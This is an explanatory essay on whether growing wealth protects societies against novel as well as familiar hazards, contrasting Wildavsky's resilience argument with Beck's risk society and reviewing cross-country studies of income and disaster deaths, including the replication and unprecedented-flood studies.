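# Does growing wealth protect societies against new technological hazards, or only against familiar ones?

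## What it means for wealth to protect a society

Rich countries lose far fewer people than poor countries to storms, floods and earthquakes. They have sturdier buildings, earlier warnings, more hospitals, and governments that can organise an evacuation. Researchers disagree about whether this advantage holds against any danger or only against those that people have met often enough to know what to prepare for. Less familiar dangers include a pandemic of an unknown virus, a financial crisis that unfolds in hours, and an accident with advanced AI.

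Los Angeles faced both kinds of hazard within about ten years. An earthquake there in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one the next year in Managua, the capital of Nicaragua, killed many times more. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky used the two earthquakes to show that wealth saves lives, in a passage that appears in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*. Earthquakes are a *familiar hazard* in California because they have recurred often enough for people to prepare from experience. In June 1981, doctors in Los Angeles described an unexplained illness in five young men, the first published report of AIDS. This was a *novel hazard*, one whose kind, size or speed lies outside what a society has prepared for. Wealth did not stop AIDS from spreading through one of the richest countries in the world, and until the mid-1990s doctors had no treatment that kept most patients alive.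 But the laboratories that found the virus and the drugs were nearly all in rich countries. AIDS can therefore serve as evidence against the view that wealth protects societies from novel hazards, if one looks at the first fifteen years, or as evidence for it, if one looks at what came after.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A *hazard* is a process or event that can cause harm, such as a flood, a virus or a failing technology. *Exposure* means the people and property within its reach. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the UN's disaster-reduction office, includes housing, infrastructure and production capacity along with people. *Vulnerability* is how much harm a hazard of a given strength does to the people and property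 exposed, and UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) attributes it to physical, social, economic and environmental conditions.

The distinction between exposure and vulnerability matters because deaths can rise while vulnerability falls. Suppose 100,000 people live on a stretch of coast, and a storm of a certain strength kills one in every 1,000 of them, or 100 people. Thirty years later the region is richer, with a warning system and better houses, and the same storm kills only one person in 2,000. But a new harbour has drawn in workers, so 400,000 people now live there and the storm kills 200. Deaths have doubled even though vulnerability, each resident's chance of dying in such a storm, has halved. Anyone who looked only at the death toll would wrongly conclude that growth had made people less safe.

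The reverse mistake is also easy to make. If a country goes fifty years without a severe storm and its death toll falls, people may credit its prosperity.

A hazard's expected deaths per year are the chance that it strikes that year, times the number of people exposed, times the share of them it kills. Total danger is the sum of these products over every hazard, including those nobody has encountered yet. Most of the disagreement about wealth is over which terms of that sum shrink with growth and whether growth adds new terms.

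### How a hazard can be new

A flood one metre higher than any on record is a familiar kind of hazard. Engineers know what water does to a wall, and emergency services know how to evacuate people. But everyone has built to the height of past floods. A rich society can afford a higher wall, though it has little reason to build one until somebody works out that such a flood is possible.

AIDS was a new kind of hazard. At first nobody knew what caused it or how it passed from person to person, so even a government with unlimited money would not have known what to spend it on. Some cases are harder to classify. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* discusses probabilistic risk assessment, the practice of calculating accident probabilities for systems such as nuclear plants. Its unprecedented events include those in which different practices and influences combine into something startling.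 Its example is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The operators may have known the individual parts well enough, but they could not tell from this what the whole plant was doing. It seems best to treat such a combination as a new kind of hazard.

Other hazards grow too fast for the response. Suppose an outbreak doubles every seven days and a government needs ten weeks to bring it under control. By then it has grown about a thousandfold. If the government cut its response time to five weeks, the outbreak would grow only thirty-two-fold. But if the next outbreak doubles every three and a half days, it will still grow about a thousandfold in those five weeks. Protection therefore depends on the *adaptation lag*, the time from a hazard's appearance until people have it under control, relative to the hazard's speed. *How Could AI Eliminate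 Humanity?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that institutions can improve and still fall behind if the technology's power to do damage grows faster than the means of controlling it. It also argues that keeping pace is not enough if the safeguards were too weak to begin with.

Novelty also depends on who is facing the hazard. A cyclone is familiar in Bangladesh and would be novel in Berlin.

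### What wealth buys

The claim that economic growth lowers vulnerability is an old one in climate economics. The economist Richard Tol (2026), in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling*, traces it to Schelling, who wrote in the 1980s and 1990s that poor countries are more vulnerable to climate change and that their vulnerability would probably fall as they developed. Tol knows of nobody who disputes that poor countries are more vulnerable, but economists disagree about the effect of growth. Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson argued in 2008 that growth makes societies more vulnerable, and several later models adopted their assumption. In DICE, the model that has dominated the field, growth has no effect on vulnerability. Tol estimates that the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne, is $126 lower if growth reduces vulnerability than if it makes no difference,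 and $58 higher if growth increases it.

If wealth does protect, it has to work through something, and there are four plausible routes.

The plainest way wealth protects a society is by paying for defences. In Bangladesh the death toll from a severe storm or flood fell from hundreds of thousands to hundreds, which Tol attributes mainly to early warning and shelters. Foreign donors paid for a substantial part of this, so Bangladeshis got the protection without first getting rich. Money can do a great deal when people know exactly what to spend it on, but the protection can be narrow. The shelters saved lives but did not reduce the material damage. Such defences also depend heavily on experience, because someone has to decide where a shelter goes and how high to build it. Spare hospital beds and an uncommitted budget do not depend on experience in the same way, though they will usually do less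 against any particular hazard than a defence built for it.

Knowledge can be divided in a similar way. Flood maps and building codes come out of earlier disasters, but basic science need not. A laboratory can, for example, read the genetic sequence of a virus that no one has seen before. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter about Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) observed that anticipating a risk depends on experience or theory, and that only theory is left where experience is unsafe. Theory is therefore the only way to get a warning before the first disaster, but Wildavsky did not want to rely on it because it is less reliable than experience.

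Wealth also tends to come with capable institutions, though not automatically. *State capacity* is a government's ability to raise revenue, make rules and carry them out, and Tol treats it as nearly the same thing as a country's public ability to adapt. Without it, money goes missing or is misspent, as happened to the funding for the Great Green Wall, a scheme to halt the spread of desert across Africa. A tax office or a competent civil service is useful in any emergency, including one without precedent. The specific rules that civil servants enforce are less useful against a new hazard, because regulators tend to write them after an accident.

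Finally, richer people will give up more for safety. Another car improves a comfortable life less than a hard one, while staying alive is worth more when life is comfortable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes some growth models in which society withholds a share of output from consumption to lower the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss). In principle, people can make this sacrifice before any disaster if they believe the danger is real, but a previous disaster is often what persuades them.

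### Wildavsky: richer is safer

Wildavsky wanted to show that wealth protects people even from dangers nobody has foreseen. He was arguing against American safety regulation, which he thought was making the country poorer in the name of safety. Wildavsky (1980), in *Richer is Safer*, imagined a historian from Mars who notices that from 1870 to 1970 every increase in industrialisation and wealth came with an increase in safety from accident and disease, "except possibly at the highest levels". A shorter version for financial analysts, also titled *Richer is Safer* (Wildavsky, 1981), added British figures on which the death rate rose as income fell, at every age. Such figures somewhat overstate the effect of money, since illness also makes people poor.

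The correlation was the easy part. The mechanism came in Wildavsky (1988), in *Searching for Safety*, which sets two strategies against each other. *Anticipation* means preventing a foreseen harm, for instance by forbidding the sale of a drug. *Resilience* means keeping general means to absorb and repair harm that no one foresaw. An inventive drug industry is an example of resilience, according to Wildavsky, in *Anticipation versus Resilience*, a chapter of the same book, because it can make new drugs for new diseases. (Usage has since widened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes under resilience the measures that make a shock less likely or less severe beforehand, alongside absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards.)

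Wildavsky thought resilience was the better strategy because people are bad at prediction. He told Michael Phillips, in the interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, that he had asked around for anything important that somebody had predicted in his lifetime, such as the computer revolution or feminism, and had found nothing. A society that tries to prevent every imaginable harm will spend most of its effort on harms that would never have happened, and will have less left for the one that does. His example was AIDS. Nobody could have prepared a remedy in advance, but a strong biotechnology industry already existed when the disease appeared.

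On this view, a society should instead build up resources that it can use for any purpose. *Risk and Safety*, a later overview that Wildavsky wrote with Adam Wildavsky, lists organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. A society acquires these by trial and error, in which many people try things, most attempts fail on a small scale, and others learn from the failures. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short's (1990) long review of the 1988 book, explains the "rule of sacrifice" behind this process. The whole stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail, and if no part may fail, the whole cannot adapt to new dangers.

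Wildavsky himself stated most of the argument's conditions. Anticipation is better when people know what will happen, when, and how to prevent it without making things worse, as with ordinary public-health measures. The 1979 letter recommends guarding in advance against the likeliest or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience. The most important condition here is that a society must be able to survive its errors and learn from them. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) say that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". Trial and error also requires that the failure of one part leave the others standing, which Short doubts for large systems whose components depend closely on one another.

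The statistics support Wildavsky less firmly than he supposed. Wildavsky and Wildavsky print American death rates for the twentieth century, which fell enormously. Tuberculosis killed about 185 people per 100,000 each year at the start of the century and 0.3 in 2003, but doctors had known the disease for a very long time. The sharpest interruption in the rise of life expectancy was the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed an estimated 675,000 Americans. Most of the record concerns familiar hazards, so it cannot show by itself that the same wealth would protect as well against new ones.

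Short disputes Wildavsky's inference that, because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short argues that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that much of the gain in health came from public monitoring, which is an anticipatory policy. There may also be thresholds of damage to the natural world beyond which recovery is impossible, and a good record before a threshold is crossed doesn't show what will happen afterward.

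Even sympathetic readers thought the relation weakens among the already rich. Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, writing in the Cato Institute's *Book Reviews*, agreed that wealthier is safer on average, but not necessarily at the margin. He pointed to a classic study of death rates in advanced countries that found an inverted U, and to relatively poor Utah, where people lived much longer than in wealthy Nevada. He blamed stress, desk work, rich food and alcohol. These hazards come with wealth, which may be why Wildavsky made an exception for its highest levels.

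### Beck: wealth makes new hazards

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986) argues in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of *Risk Society*, that in advanced industrial societies producing wealth systematically produces risks as well. He contrasts the stench of medieval cities, which came from too little sanitation, with modern hazards such as radioactivity and pesticide residues, which come from too much industry. People put up with such side effects while they were hungry, but once hunger has receded, the side effects become the main problem.

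Beck argues that new technological hazards differ from older ones in ways that make the usual protections ineffective. People cannot see or smell radiation, so they depend on scientists to tell them it is there. The harm spreads beyond the area around the factory and can reach people not yet born. Insurance does not work because the accidents are not limited in place and time, as ordinary ones are. Beck gives the example of nuclear plants, which cannot be privately insured.

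Beck accepts that money buys safety. The rich live further from the smokestacks and eat better food, and for a long time risks fell mostly on the poor. But he thinks people are becoming less able to buy their way out of risk, because rich and poor drink from the same water main and breathe the same air. His slogan is "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He also thinks the damage eventually reaches those who caused it. Between 1951 and 1983, West German farmers raised their use of artificial fertiliser from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare, while grain yields only doubled and potato yields rose by a fifth. Meanwhile, intensive farming was wearing down the soil they depended on.

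The evidence for Beck's argument is weak. In *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, the sociologist Gabe Mythen (2005) criticizes Beck for relying on a few catastrophic examples, offering little data, and mixing calculable risks with hypothetical dangers. Mythen also finds that risk still mostly follows the old inequalities, as one would expect if wealth still protected those who have it. Beck doesn't count the lives lost and saved, so he cannot show that the new hazards outweigh the old ones that industry removed.

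Wildavsky would have agreed with much of Beck's argument. He held that the same things bring both benefit and harm. For example, chlorine makes water safe to drink but also forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen. He thought the balance was clearly favourable because people kept living longer. The two mainly disagree about whether rising average lifespans are any guide to rare, very large losses. Wildavsky's method works on small, frequent harms, but a nuclear war, Beck's worst case, would leave nobody able to learn from it.

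### Three answers and what they predict

These arguments leave three rival answers, which agree about storms and earthquakes and disagree about nearly everything else.

| Answer | Recurring hazards | First encounter with a novel hazard | Later encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth protects generally | Richer societies lose fewer lives | They still lose fewer, and gain control sooner | The advantage continues |
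| Wealth protects only against the familiar | Richer societies lose fewer lives | Income makes little difference | An advantage appears and grows with experience |
| Wealth lowers old risks and creates new ones | Richer societies lose fewer lives | Harm often starts in rich societies or in what they produce | Harm falls if the early accidents were survivable; otherwise total danger can keep rising |

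First encounters with a hazard are the most informative cases because no one has had time to learn from experience. If richer countries do no better than poorer ones when a new virus arrives, and pull ahead only when it returns, then the protection wealth gave them depended on experience. If they do better from the start, Wildavsky's all-purpose resources are helping. Inverted U-shaped curves, in which harm rises and then falls as income grows, are less conclusive than they seem. They fit the view that growth creates new hazards, but Wildavsky would also expect harm to fall through trial and error.

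Hazards that have not yet struck are the hardest to judge from past records. Suppose familiar hazards kill 1,000 people in a country in an average year, and growth cuts that to 500. If the same growth brings a technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that kills a million people, that adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, so the total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Yet the country has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a century without the accident, and its mortality statistics would then show only that deaths had halved.

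## Cross-country statistics on income and deaths from natural disasters

Defenders of all three answers agree that richer societies lose fewer lives to recurring hazards, and the raw numbers support this. Mercer and Reed (2013), in *Replication of "Economic Development and the Impacts of Natural Disasters"*, tabulate 3,210 deadly disasters between 1960 and 2003. On average, each disaster killed 342 people in developing countries and 56 in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It is much less clear how much of that gap comes from income. Estimates of income's effect range from large to indistinguishable from zero, depending on which disasters the researchers count and what they hold constant.

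### The EM-DAT database

Most of these studies use the Emergency Events Database, or EM-DAT, which a research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium has run since 1988. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues (2025) explain in *EM-DAT* that they compile it from news-agency reports, Red Cross and United Nations bulletins, and the catalogues of reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. An event enters the public database if at least two sources mention it and it killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or an appeal for foreign help. The database holds more than 26,000 disasters since 1900. Nearly two thirds come from natural hazards, mostly floods and storms, and the rest are industrial and transport accidents.

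Delforge and colleagues describe several gaps in their own database, EM-DAT. Before the 1990s the compilers had only a few printed sources, so many small disasters are missing, and much of the apparent rise in disasters between the 1960s and the 2000s comes from better reporting. Coverage of sub-Saharan Africa is still thin. EM-DAT has always excluded pandemics, so it can't be used to study them.

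Among the hazards that EM-DAT does cover, heat has the poorest data on deaths. Heat often kills by aggravating other illnesses, so researchers usually estimate its toll as *excess mortality*, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. A country that doesn't register deaths can't calculate this. The Standard's *Climate change fuels disasters but deaths don't add up* quotes an estimate of 546,000 heat-related deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, from the Lancet Countdown, an academic project on climate and health. EM-DAT's *2024 EMDAT report* gives an average of 65,566 deaths a year from 2004 to 2023 for all disasters combined.

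A few enormous disasters also dominate the totals. Storms killed 184,237 people in the decade before 2015 and 36,652 between 2015 and 2025, according to the EM-DAT figures in The Standard. Most of that drop is due to one cyclone, Nargis in Myanmar in 2008, which accounts for about 138,000 of the earlier deaths. No flood was comparably deadly in either period, and flood deaths fell only from 66,043 to 55,423.

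### The standard regression

Studies usually use regression, which estimates how deaths vary with income when other measured factors are held constant. In the best-known early example, *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), Matthew Kahn compared annual disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. He found that rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths from them. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

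Hideki Toya and Mark Skidmore looked at individual disasters instead of yearly totals. Skidmore and Toya (2005), in *Economic Development and the Impacts of Natural Disasters*, reported smaller losses in countries with higher incomes, more schooling, more foreign trade, more complete financial systems and smaller governments. For the journal version of 2007 they took the disasters that EM-DAT recorded in 151 countries from 1960 to 2003 and fitted this equation:

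ln(deaths) = a + b × ln(income per head) + c × schooling + d × trade + e × finance + f × government size + controls + error

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm, and the controls are population, land area and the type of disaster. Because the equation uses the logarithms of both deaths and income, b is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which deaths change when income is 1 percent higher and everything else in the equation stays the same.

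Toya and Skidmore estimated b, the elasticity of deaths with respect to income, at −0.152 for all countries together. Since 2^−0.152 is 0.90, a disaster that kills 100 people in one country would kill about 90 in a country twice as rich. The margin of error runs from about one to about 18 avoided deaths. Among OECD countries alone, the elasticity was −1.533, about ten times as large, so doubling income would avoid about 65 deaths in every 100.

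The all-country figure probably understates how much development reduces deaths, because the equation holds schooling constant, and a country that doubles its income usually keeps its children in school longer too. In Toya and Skidmore's results, each additional year of schooling among adults is associated with about 9 percent fewer deaths. If schooling rose by two years as income doubled, the equation would predict 75 deaths, compared with 90 from the income alone.

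### Disasters that rich countries prevented

Disaster databases omit floods that sea walls prevent. This can badly distort the estimated effect of income, even if every figure in the database is right.

Suppose ten storms strike a poor country and ten identical storms strike a rich one. In the poor country, eight storms kill 20 people each and two kill 200 each, for a total of 560 deaths and an average of 56 per storm. In the rich country, walls and shelters prevent all harm from the eight smaller storms and reduce deaths in the two big ones to 100 each. The rich country loses 200 people, 64 percent fewer than the poor one. But only its two worst storms enter the database, with an average of 100 deaths, so a researcher comparing deaths per recorded disaster would conclude that storms are deadlier in rich countries.

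EM-DAT might still include the eight smaller storms if they drove enough people from their homes, but a regression on the logarithm of deaths would have to leave them out, because they killed no one and zero has no logarithm. Mercer and Reed call this truncation bias and expect it to push the estimated effect of income towards zero.

Gaps in reporting can bias the estimate in the other direction. If news agencies miss more of the small disasters in poor countries, the disasters recorded there will be deadlier on average, and poor countries will look worse than they are. About 41 percent of the OECD disasters in Toya and Skidmore's data killed ten people or fewer, against 27 percent of those in developing countries. Protection explains some of that difference, and better record-keeping may explain some of it too. Ward and Shively tried to allow for reporting gaps in *Disaster Risk, Social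 Vulnerability, and Economic Development*, which uses EM-DAT records from 1980 to 2007. After controlling for exposure and for factors that affect reporting, they found that low-income countries were still significantly more likely to suffer climate-related disasters.

A better remedy is to start from measurements of the hazards themselves. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021), an earlier paper by Tol, uses a catalogue called GAME, which draws on seismographs, wind gauges, thermometers and rain gauges and therefore includes earthquakes and storms that hurt nobody. For each of six hazards, Tol first estimated the chance that an extreme event led to any reported deaths, and then how many people it killed if it killed anyone. Richer countries were less likely to report any deaths. Among events that killed people, income was clearly related to the number of deaths only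 for heatwaves, which killed more people in richer countries, perhaps because those countries count heat deaths better. When Tol combined the two steps, richer countries were less vulnerable to every hazard except earthquakes.

So most of the benefit of wealth lies in harmful events that never happen, which a regression on EM-DAT's death tolls leaves out.

### Mercer and Reed's replication

Toya and Skidmore gave Mercer and Reed their original data. Mercer and Reed reproduced the published results exactly, then changed one thing at a time to see whether the results would hold.

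For the disasters still in EM-DAT, updating the data shrank the income elasticity of deaths from −0.158 to −0.097. The estimate was no longer statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce one that large more than 5 percent of the time. The entire change came from revised numbers for schooling and the size of government. Income rises and falls with both, so revising either changes how much of the fall in deaths the regression attributes to income. Adding the disasters up to 2009 made almost no difference.

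Mercer and Reed also added *fixed effects*. A country fixed effect is a separate constant for each country, and it accounts for whatever stays the same about that country throughout the period, such as Japan's position on several geological faults. The regression therefore compares each country with itself at different times. A year fixed effect accounts for changes that affected every country in a given year, such as better weather satellites.

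Their other change was to use an interval regression to deal with truncation and extreme values. If a disaster killed five people or fewer, or 1,000 or more, they entered only that range, not the exact toll, so that very low or very high tolls would not sway the result too much.

The table gives income elasticities of deaths per disaster, based on 3,474 disasters in 69 countries that had at least five each. The percentages are the share of deaths avoided per disaster if income doubles, and an asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5 percent level.

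| Fixed effects added | Ordinary regression | Interval regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.210 (14%) | −0.135 (9%) |
| Year | −0.320* (20%) | −0.255 (16%) |
| Country | −0.591* (34%) | −0.664* (37%) |
| Country and year | −0.107 (7%) | −0.046 (3%) |

With country effects alone, a doubling of income is associated with about a third fewer deaths per disaster. But most countries grew richer over those decades while forecasting, medicine and communications improved nearly everywhere, so this estimate attributes the effects of all these changes to income. With year effects added, the estimate depends only on whether countries that grew faster than the rest also saw their death tolls fall faster. Mercer and Reed found almost no such relationship. They concluded that the relationship between income and disaster deaths in other studies is "inherently fragile" because income is so entangled with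 the other variables.

The OECD estimate was no more robust. The elasticity shrank from about −1.5 to −0.343 in the interval regression with year effects and was no longer significant. The group had only 15 countries and four disasters with 1,000 or more deaths, so a few events could have produced the original figure.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an elasticity from this literature in a forecast. A climate economist who multiplies −0.152 by fifty years of expected growth is relying on an estimate that loses statistical significance with updated schooling data.

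The ordinary regression with country and year fixed effects is weak evidence that wealth does not reduce disaster deaths. It gives an elasticity of −0.107, with a margin of error from 28 percent fewer deaths per doubling of income to 20 percent more. Toya and Skidmore's original estimate lies well inside that range. The range is wide because a country's income seldom strays far from its long-run path, so little variation is left once the regression removes each country's average and each year's average.

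The interval regression doesn't correct for truncation either. Statisticians can adjust for missing events if they know the rule that excluded them, but EM-DAT has several entry rules, and Mercer and Reed found hundreds of entries with fewer than ten deaths. Entering small death tolls as a range may help with events near the threshold for inclusion, but it cannot recover storms that the database left out. Mercer and Reed describe their method as ad hoc.

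Year effects also exclude some of the protection that wealth paid for. Rich countries built most of the weather satellites, and forecasts that use them now reach poor countries too. A Bangladeshi fisherman who gets a cyclone warning benefits mostly from other countries' wealth, and a comparison between countries misses that benefit.

The results for economic damage differed from those for deaths. Damage as a share of GDP fell as income rose in every version of the analysis that covered all countries, with elasticities from about −1.6 to −4.0. Toya and Skidmore had found an elasticity of only −0.115. Some of the fall is arithmetic, because a storm that destroys the same dollar value takes a smaller share of a larger economy. That alone would give an elasticity of −1, even if wealth gave no protection. Mercer and Reed suggest that foreign aid can make up for poor hospitals after a disaster,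 while nothing makes up for flimsy buildings, but they did not test this.

### Deaths as a share of the people exposed

Deaths per disaster depend on exposure as well as vulnerability. Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, divided the deaths in each event by the number of people exposed to it. They used the reinsurer Munich Re's database, which gave them 16,412 floods, storms, heatwaves, cold spells and droughts from 1980 to 2016. They used population maps to count the people inside a circle around each event's centre, with a radius of between 50 and 400 kilometres in different versions of the analysis. For river and coastal floods, they counted only people living on flood plains.

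The death rate, averaged over all hazards and both income groups, was about 6.5 times lower in 2007–2016 than in 1980–1989. It fell faster in poorer countries, so the gap between poorer and richer countries narrowed from more than tenfold to 4.4-fold. The remaining gap was small for ordinary river floods, at 1.5 times, and large for coastal floods and windstorms, at about nine times. Formetta and Feyen point out that sea defences are expensive and that protecting a country from wind means changing how people build over a very wide area. Death rates fell most steeply with income among the poorest countries and flattened among the richer ones.

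Heat was again the exception, with richer countries recording higher death rates. Underreporting in poor countries probably explains much of this. But heatwaves killed about 68,000 people in Europe in 2003 and about 56,000 in Russia in 2010, both fairly rich places that were not used to such heat.

The 6.5-fold fall in the death rate may be an overestimate. Formetta and Feyen used the median event in each year, and the number of recorded events rose by about 17 a year from a low starting point, while total deaths showed no significant trend. If reporters in the 1980s missed many small disasters that they would now record, the median death rate would have fallen even if nobody had become safer. Formetta and Feyen also grouped countries by their present income, so China counts as one of the richer countries even in the years when it was poor. This makes the early gap between rich and poor look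 smaller than it was.

B. B. Cael (2025), in *Climate Hazard Mortality*, avoids much of the reporting problem by limiting the data to nearly 2,000 of the deadliest events in EM-DAT since 1988. Cael modelled how often deadly events happen with a Poisson distribution, the standard tool for counting rare events, and how many people each one kills with a generalized Pareto distribution, which suits quantities where a few cases are far larger than the rest. The model allowed both distributions to change over time.

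Deadly floods and storms in Asia became less frequent and killed fewer people when they occurred. Cael estimates that lower vulnerability saved about 350,000 lives, with a range of 220,000 to 560,000, and calls the estimate conservative. The University of Chicago's *What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths*, a summary of the study, reports that deadly floods and storms became more frequent in Africa, apparently because more people now live on land that floods. Deaths from extreme temperatures rose in Europe, where heatwaves have become more common relative to cold spells. Development is the most plausible explanation for the decline in Asia, but Cael estimated trends over time and did not test the effect of income directly.

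*Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk* (2026), by Khalil Teber and colleagues, matched more than 7,000 climate-related disasters between 1990 and 2020 with the Human Development Index of the region each one struck. The index combines income, schooling and life expectancy, so it measures more than wealth. People in the least developed regions were 8.2 times as likely to die in a storm as people in the most developed ones, though the margin of error runs from about 2 to 23 times. They were three times as likely to die in a flood, according to Leipzig University's *Why climate disasters hit people in some regions particularly hard* (2026).

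Regional data were an improvement on national data because a disaster seldom strikes a whole country, and national averages hide large differences within places like India and China. Teber and colleagues also found that, at low and medium levels of development, people in regions that lag behind their country's average are especially vulnerable.

### Risk that rises before it falls

Some of these statistics parallel Beck's argument that wealth brings its own hazards. Kellenberg and Mobarak (2008), in *Does rising income increase or decrease damage risk from natural disasters?*, used yearly data for many countries and found that the risk from floods, landslides and windstorms rises with income until roughly $3,000 to $5,000 a head, then falls. They attribute the rise to families in poor but growing countries choosing to move to cities on coasts and rivers, where the jobs are worth the danger,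 before they can pay for much protection. They did not find this pattern for earthquakes, where people's choices have less effect on their risk.

Exposure mostly explains this inverted U. Formetta and Feyen measured vulnerability as deaths per person exposed and found that it fell as income rose across almost the whole income range. Floods at the lowest incomes were a possible exception, because the smooth curve fitted the data badly there and death rates may rise slightly before they fall. Total deaths can still rise as incomes grow, as in the harbour example.

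Protection can also encourage people to take more risk. Stéphane Hallegatte modelled this for the World Bank in *An exploration of the link between development, economic growth, and natural risk*, and applied the model to hurricane floods in New Orleans. If a growing city packs more buildings onto the same land, its flood defences cost less per building, so the city gains by building better ones and floods become rarer. But when the water does get through, it destroys much more, and losses in a disaster grow faster than the economy. The model covers financial losses and not deaths, which evacuation can prevent. It suggests that a rich city's long run without floods may be a poor guide to the damage from a flood its defences weren't designed to withstand.

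### Income or state capacity

Most defences that save lives in floods and storms are public works, and even a rich person cannot buy a national warning system. Tol gives the example of the Netherlands, where the famous dike-building programme began shortly after a new constitution in the late 1840s created a strong central government accountable to a broad share of the population. On this view, income may matter mainly because richer countries tend to have capable states.

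In the roughly eighty studies that Tol reviews, poverty is the factor most often associated with heavy losses, followed by bad government. Earthquakes, for example, kill more people in more corrupt countries. But many of these studies use EM-DAT and share its gaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests. They also measure the quality of a state in different ways. Toya and Skidmore found fewer deaths where governments were smaller, but this may only mean that a government can spend a large share of GDP and still be bad at building dikes.

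Tol therefore measured state capacity by tax revenue relative to GDP and by the share of that revenue that comes from income tax, which is harder to collect than a stamp duty. EM-DAT alone gave mixed and mostly insignificant results. In the GAME data, countries with larger tax revenues were less likely to report deaths from an extreme event, but they had more deaths when there were any. As in the example of the ten storms, a larger state prevents the smaller disasters, so the remaining ones are worse on average.

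When Tol added country fixed effects, the estimated effects largely disappeared for every variable except the severity of the event and income per head. This test would favour income even if the state were what saved lives, because it compares each country with itself over a few decades. Income changes every year, but a government's ability to tax may take a generation to change, so it hardly varies in that comparison.

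Some of the correlation with income also exists because disasters slow economic growth, especially in poor countries, where families and firms have little insurance or savings to rebuild with. Places with violent weather may be poor partly because of it, which makes wealth look more protective than it is.

The fall in Bangladesh's cyclone deaths is hard to explain by income alone. The cyclone of 1970 killed more than 300,000 people there, while Amphan, one of the strongest storms on record in the Bay of Bengal, killed 26 in 2020, according to Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* (2024). Bangladesh got richer in those fifty years, but it was still much poorer than the OECD countries, and donors had paid for part of its cyclone protection.

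Teber and colleagues found that people in poorer regions of a country are more likely to die in a flood than people in its richer regions. These regions share a central government, so national institutions cannot fully explain the difference. Either local wealth matters, or the state does less for people in poor provinces. Tol thinks there are now enough studies of correlations and would like researchers to look for causes, for instance by comparing places on either side of a border, which can face the same storm under different governments.

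## Studies comparing experienced events with unprecedented ones

Disaster databases mostly record storms and floods of a size the affected places had experienced before, so the death tolls from these events cannot show how far protection extends to unprecedented ones. A more direct test is to look at what happens when a flood or drought is much stronger than the last one in the same place.

Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, collected 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. The events in each pair struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. The researchers scored how hazard, exposure, vulnerability, the quality of risk management and harm changed from the first event to the second. Scores run from −2 for a large decrease to +2 for a large increase, and a change of less than about 50 percent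 usually counts as small. Harm includes deaths, monetary damage, indirect losses such as cancelled holidays, and health effects. For droughts, the team left out deaths because the accompanying heat had caused them.

In Kreibich and colleagues' results, most places had learned something from the earlier event. Vulnerability fell between the two events in 80 percent of the pairs, and risk management improved in 71 percent. Whether these improvements were enough depended on the strength of the later event.

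| Later event compared with the earlier one | Pairs | More harm | Similar harm | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much stronger | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Somewhat stronger | 11 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Equally strong or weaker | 27 | 2 | 7 | 18 |

Kreibich and colleagues call the seven much stronger events unprecedented, because local people had probably never experienced anything like them.

Jakarta is a good example of learning from a disaster. In 2007 a flood expected about once in 50 years killed 79 people and did €1.3 billion of direct damage. Afterwards the authorities mapped the flood risk and trained residents, and in 2008 Indonesia set up a national disaster agency. The next big flood, in 2013, killed 38 people (52 percent fewer) and did €0.76 billion of damage (42 percent less). But fewer people and buildings were in its path, and it was also weaker, of a size expected about once in 30 years,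 so some of the improvement was luck. The city's floods of 2002 and 2007 are a cleaner comparison because they were about equally strong. The 2007 flood did less harm even though many more people and buildings were in its path.

### Design limits

Wealth and recent experience of flooding did not help the Swedish city of Malmö much in 2014. The amount of rain that fell there in six hours is expected about once in 135 years, while the storm a few years earlier had been a one-in-24-year event. Sewers in the densest parts of the city could not carry the water, and basements flooded. The 2014 storm caused €66 million in damage, compared with €6 million in the earlier one.

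People who depend on a sewer, levee or reservoir hardly notice the hazard until the load exceeds what the structure can handle, and then the protection may fail almost entirely. After a two-year drought in 2003–2004, Cape Town added a large dam to its water supply in 2009 and prepared ways to restrict demand. A four-year drought from 2015 to 2018 still reduced the city's reserves to virtually zero and cost about €180 million, much more than the earlier drought.

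Engineers could build for larger events, but authorities rarely act until after a disaster. Kreibich and colleagues attribute this partly to people judging extreme events more likely once they have lived through one. Protection therefore tends to be built for events about as large as the last disaster.

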